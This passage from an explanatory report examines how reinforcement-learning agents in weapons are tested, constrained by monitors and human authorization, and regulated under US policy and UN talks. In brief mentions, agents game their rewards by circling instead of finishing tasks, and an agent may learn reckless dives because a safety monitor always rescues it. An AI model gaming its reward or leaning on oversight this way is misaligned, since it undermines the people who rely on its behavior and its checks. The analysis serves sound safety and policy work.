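The simplest reply to the argument is to freeze the policy, which prevents that kind of change. The system then remains the exact version that developers tested, so the test results still apply. This reply is weaker for systems that receive frequent updates, like the agents in the X-62A. Freezing also does not solve the central difficulty, since the evader began circling with a frozen policy.

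A stronger reply is that developers can learn how an agent behaves by testing it, without deducing its behavior from the reward. If an agent gets through 3,000 varied test engagements without a dangerous error, its rate of such errors is probably below 0.1 percent, provided that real engagements resemble the tests. Training doesn't have to include every case either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that when the coin's position varied within the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

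It is hard to know in advance how much variety in training is enough. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent kept using location as a shortcut until its target could appear across quite a large area. Spazian and colleagues conclude that testing can't necessarily cover every problem a complex system might meet in a complex environment. An average error rate is also less reassuring when an enemy is searching for the untested cases. Methods for testing and constraining agents matter so much because neither the reward nor the training record is enough to establish whether a weapon will behave predictably.

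Hand-written rules and human crews also cause surprises, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a learned agent never do so. The rule that Palmas compared with his drone-defense agent, as printed, gave the most weight to the least valuable zone, presumably by mistake. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

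However, a reader can find the mistake in Palmas's formula without running an engagement, but can't find mistakes by reading a network's weights. Crews also differ in training and temperament, so one may catch an error that another would make, whereas ten air-defense batteries running the same policy could all misjudge the same airliner.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Spazian and colleagues note that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure they could not have specifically anticipated, even though everyone knows autonomous systems sometimes fail.

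Finally, surprise can be an advantage, and an air force might reasonably want an agent that invents tactics its enemies have never seen. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, some professional players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. The move broke a convention that players learn as children, and it helped win the game. Dharna and colleagues attribute discoveries like this to the same process that led the boat to circle in the lagoon.

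But an agent can surprise the enemy and still be predictable to its own side in the ways that matter. An evading jet could choose at random between breaking left and breaking right, so that nobody can predict its next turn. Its commander would still know that it will break one way or the other, stay within its assigned airspace and not fire without permission. If commanders can rely on limits like these, they can accept a great deal of unpredictability in how an aircraft maneuvers, but they have much less reason to accept it in the choice of what to attack.

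## How can such systems be tested, constrained and regulated?

Developers can test a finished agent and build limits around it, and governments can decide which agents their militaries may use. Those decisions depend heavily on the tests because regulators can't judge whether a neural network is acceptable by reading it.

### What a clean test record shows

If an agent completes n independent trials without a particular harmful action, such as firing at a friendly aircraft, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate of that action per trial is about 3/n for large n. This limit is the rate p at which the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5 percent.

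After 3,000 trials without a harmful action, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a military then used the agent 5,000 times, five harmful actions would be consistent with the test. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a harmful action, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with real jets. One harmful action in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

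The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. If 30 of the 3,000 trials included an airliner, only those 30 are direct evidence of how the agent treats airliners, and its error rate for airliners could still be as high as nearly 10 percent. If no trial included one, the tests set no limit on that rate.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 trials, but if the agent's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, they provide little more information than 30 independent trials.

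A test also becomes less informative if developers retrain the agent after each failure and rerun the same scenarios, because the agent gradually adapts to them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon that trains on many kinds of terrain but is field-tested only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to European conditions could make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training covered them. Testers therefore need some scenarios that the developers have never seen, and a new count after any change that could affect the agent's behavior.

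Testers can look for weaknesses that an enemy might exploit by training an opponent to defeat the agent, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. This finds failures much faster than random trials, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur without such an opponent. If the search finds no failures, a better search still might.

### Limits, monitors and human approval

Since no test can rule out every failure, developers also add safeguards during training or around the finished agent.

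| Safeguard | What it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action limit | Any command outside a fixed range, whatever caused it | A permitted action that is wrong in the situation |
| Runtime monitor | A measurable danger, such as an approaching crash | A danger that it can't measure, or one with no safe way out |
| Constrained training | Frequent harm in situations that training covers | Harm in rare or unfamiliar situations |
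| Human authorization | A bad target or bad timing that a person can recognize | A plausible-looking error, or one that happens too fast |

An action limit is ordinary software placed between the policy and the controls or weapons. It can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude or inside a permitted area, or prevent it from firing at anything on a protected list. The masks in weapon-target assignment work this way. Developers can check the limit without understanding the neural network, but the limit depends on accurate information. If jamming makes an aircraft miscalculate its position, it can leave the permitted area without triggering the limit.

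A runtime monitor continuously checks the situation and switches control from the agent to a simpler controller when danger approaches. To prevent a crash, for example, it can keep calculating whether the simpler controller could still pull the aircraft out of its current dive. It switches controllers when the margin for recovery gets too small and returns control to the agent after the recovery. A wider margin leaves more room for errors in the calculation but interrupts more useful maneuvers.

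This approach requires a safe fallback. An aircraft can usually level off and climb, but an air-defense system often has no equivalent, because holding fire, which is safe if the approaching object is an airliner, may be fatal if it is a missile.

The monitor can also affect what the agent learns. If designers leave the monitor out of training, the agent may later regain control in a position it never encountered in training. If they include it, the agent may learn to dive recklessly because the monitor always rescues it. Penalizing each rescue would discourage this.

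Constrained training adds a cost, such as the number of friendly aircraft hit, and keeps it separate from the reward. The algorithm then tries to

maximize E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where E means the average over many engagements and d is a limit that the designers choose. A common method subtracts λ × cost from the return. It raises the penalty weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Designers therefore choose how much harm to accept, and the algorithm finds the penalty. Selmonaj and colleagues worked the other way around in their air-combat experiments, comparing two penalties for friendly fire and keeping the one that allowed more of it.

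Because the constraint applies to an average, a limit of one friendly hit per 100 engagements would permit a policy that hits a friendly aircraft every time in a situation that makes up 1 percent of training. The constraint also does not ensure that the policy stays within the limit in situations outside training. Even in familiar situations, the finished policy may exceed the limit because the algorithm only approximates the best solution.

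An operator who must authorize the agent's actions can use information that the agent lacks, such as news of a ceasefire or a report of refugees on a road. Human authorization cannot prevent flight-control errors that unfold in a fraction of a second, and it depends on the operator having the time and confidence to disagree with the agent.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose 1 in 100 of an agent's proposals is a wrong strike, and an operator misses 1 in 10 of those. If the two errors are unrelated, 1 in 1,000 proposals leads to a wrong strike. But if the agent makes its mistakes when the video is blurred, and the operator relies on the same video, the operator may miss nearly all of them, and the rate would stay close to 1 in 100.

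### RAND's case for narrow uses

The larger the task, the harder it is to test an agent or check its proposals. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, examines this problem for operational-level command, which coordinates forces across a campaign. The researchers asked whether programs that beat experts at strategy games could also help a commander with complex processes that lead to a few important decisions.

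Bunch and colleagues concluded that the US military would probably have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists. Larger tasks require more training data and larger simulation models, and they make it harder to define exactly what the agent should learn. The researchers found published solutions to many of the individual problems, but none that covered all the problems a broad military application would probably face.

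They also expect trust to limit the size of applications. People can evaluate an agent's work on a process they currently perform themselves, but are likely to distrust its decisions about a process too large for them to assess. The report therefore recommends starting with smaller problems, which carry less risk and could provide experience for larger ones.

That advice fits the evidence from wargames. Möbius and colleagues' agent needed a billion simulation steps for a battalion-level game, and a campaign involves far more units and decisions. The report also recommends that the military establish how reinforcement learning improves on existing technology. This matters because several of the assignment studies compared their agents only with weak rules.

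A narrow use can still be dangerous. Deciding whether to fire at a single aircraft is a much smaller problem than planning a campaign, but a mistake could kill hundreds of people. The size of a task affects how well people can test the agent, but the possible harm has to be judged separately. An agent may also help most when people can't check its work, because too many missiles are approaching for them to evaluate every choice.

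Simmons-Edler and colleagues would go further than RAND and ban AI systems that give orders to human soldiers. They are mainly concerned with language models that act as commanders, but the ban would also cover a wargame agent like Möbius's if it commanded real troops.

### Can an agent learn proportionality?

Designers could try to include the law in what an agent learns, instead of limiting the agent from outside. The hardest rule to include is proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

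A simple version of the reward would be

reward = military advantage − w × civilian harm

The weight w sets how much military advantage offsets a given amount of civilian harm, but the law specifies no such number. With any fixed w, a large enough advantage would outweigh any given amount of harm. The formula also omits the legal duties never to target civilians deliberately and to take feasible precautions to spare them. Designers would have to add these as separate constraints.

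Another approach is to learn from experts' assessments. In 2021, Clara Maathuis and two colleagues published a model of proportionality for cyber operations. They developed it by analyzing real operations and realistic invented ones, and by interviewing technical and military experts. The model used fuzzy logic, which lets a rule treat harm as partly "low" and partly "medium". Four experts then evaluated it on two cases.

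That model did not use reinforcement learning, but rules like these can supply a reward. In training, an agent would receive a description of a possible attack, classify the attack as proportionate or disproportionate, and earn a reward when its answer agreed with the rules. It would learn from the experts' simplified account of the law, without any experience of what happens to civilians after a strike.

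If such an agent agreed with the rules 95 percent of the time, it would have copied them fairly well, but the rules themselves could still be wrong, and the remaining 5 percent could include the most serious cases. Even with perfect agreement, the agent would be no better than the original rules, which a lawyer can at least read. If the rules already run as software, a military could use them directly and avoid the copying errors.

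A more demanding test would give the agent and several independent military lawyers the same new cases. The lawyers would disagree about some of them, so researchers could check how often the agent agrees with the lawyers compared with how often they agree with each other. The cases should include facts that the designers didn't include as inputs, such as a school that has reopened or a warning that civilians couldn't have received. A lawyer can recognize that an unexpected fact matters, but an agent can't respond to one that is missing from its input.

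A model's agreement with experts therefore doesn't amount to legal judgment. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available, and people remain responsible for that judgment. A model could still help them by estimating harm or flagging a strike that experts would almost certainly reject. But if commanders began to treat the absence of a warning as approval, they would repeat the model's mistakes.

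### Legal review and the US directive

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that existing humanitarian law applies to them, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants, on proportionality and on precautions.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policies. Each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish them.

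Article 36 sets no acceptable error rate and no minimum number of tests. Reviewers have to infer much of the behavior of a weapon controlled by a neural network from tests, which have the limits described above. Retraining can change that behavior after the review, so a state that takes the duty seriously has to decide which updates need a new review.

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons first issued in 2012. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and relies on testing, training and design to make this possible. It does not require a person to approve every strike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators must have training and procedures that help them understand the system's limits in realistic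 conditions, and controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators."

The directive's strictest procedure requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lets the deputy secretary of defense waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need." An earlier Pentagon statement suggested that no weapon had ever been required to go through the review, although later statements were more ambiguous.

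Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticize the directive for requiring a new review after substantial changes without defining "substantial." It also does not specify how often to reevaluate a system that keeps learning. They prefer British guidance from 2024, which proposes outside audits and prohibits handing certain decisions to autonomous agents, but note that it is not binding either.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that any rapid revision concerned him. He asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise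 judgment.

Analysts disagree about how much the definitions should change. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. Such a definition would be more likely than one based on the weapon itself to include an assignment agent that only recommends targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the definitions over completely rewriting them.

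Some US policy is moving toward more autonomy. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The difference between monitoring and authorization matters most when an operator is distracted or unsure, because doing nothing prevents a strike that needs authorization but lets one go ahead if the operator is only monitoring.

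The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. New guidance on setting it up came two months after Hegseth proposed it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The UN talks

International talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support.

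A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Because this definition is based on what the weapon does, it could cover both a Harpy with its fixed list of radar signals and a munition with a learned policy.

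In January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems.

According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a later preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on September 4. The text is not binding. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment and that campaigners thought the definition and the protections for civilians had become weaker. Human Rights Watch (2026) also called the report watered down but welcomed the record number of states that supported negotiating binding rules.

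The treaty's review conference followed from November 16 to 21. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other campaign organizations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

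The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

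The outcome commits states to more work on an agreement but creates no new prohibition. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the mandate a significant achievement that kept a binding treaty possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026.

States could also negotiate at the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a vote. In October, 163 states in one of its committees supported a resolution calling for negotiations. States could reach a treaty faster this way, but it would bind only those that joined, and the countries that build many of these weapons might not join.

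### What should new rules prohibit?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC argues that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. To ban unpredictable weapons, states would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much, since some risk remains even after thousands of trials without a failure. A ban on targeting people directly would be easier to define, although attacks on vehicles and buildings also kill people.

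Bode and Watts propose prohibiting machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it could make individual targeting decisions harder to predict and explain, and could weaken accountability for them. The ban would not require measuring predictability, and it would still allow learned flight control. It would cover both supervised image recognition and policies trained with rewards, which makes sense because either can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

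But the ban would also prohibit a recognition system that proved better than simple software at telling an ambulance from a truck, while allowing a Harpy that reliably attacks a radar beside a hospital. Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing it, because a software update could add a learned targeting function without changing the weapon's appearance.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for systems that meet two criteria. First, machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must create risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, it must contribute to decisions or advice about using lethal force, whether or not a person supervises.

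Palmas's drone-defense agent would clearly meet these criteria even if it only advised an operator, and so would Centaur, which told the Gripen's pilot when to fire. Harpy clearly would not, because it needs no machine learning. An agent that only steers a munition to a point a person has chosen would be a borderline case. Although Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the criteria behavior-based, the first depends partly on how the developers built the system, so two weapons that made the same mistakes could face different oversight.

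Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international standards for testing the systems that qualify, including how well they maintain their performance in new conditions. A voluntary group of states would keep the standards up to date, and each government would test its own weapons without revealing sensitive details. This arrangement would be more flexible than a treaty, but a state that disliked a standard could ignore it or leave the group.

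Reuters reported in September that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to new binding rules. One reasonable argument for relying on existing law is that it applies to weapons regardless of how they were built, so it doesn't need rewriting whenever development methods change. Another is that new rules might restrain only the states willing to follow them. But existing law leaves each state to judge its own weapons, usually in secret, and gives reviewers no common standard for how much testing is enough.

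A different objection, raised at a 2024 Red Cross conference session, is that focusing on predictability is unlikely to prevent the worst outcomes. A weapon can do exactly what its commander expects and still be used to massacre civilians. Greater reliability could make such weapons more attractive to armed groups or governments that intend to commit atrocities.

This is a good reason not to treat predictability as sufficient, but commanders still need it. They can't judge whether an attack is proportionate without some idea of what the weapon will hit and who will be nearby. Limits on an attack's target types, area and duration would make its effects easier to foresee. A ban on targeting people, if states enforced it, would also rule out some attacks even when the weapon was predictable.
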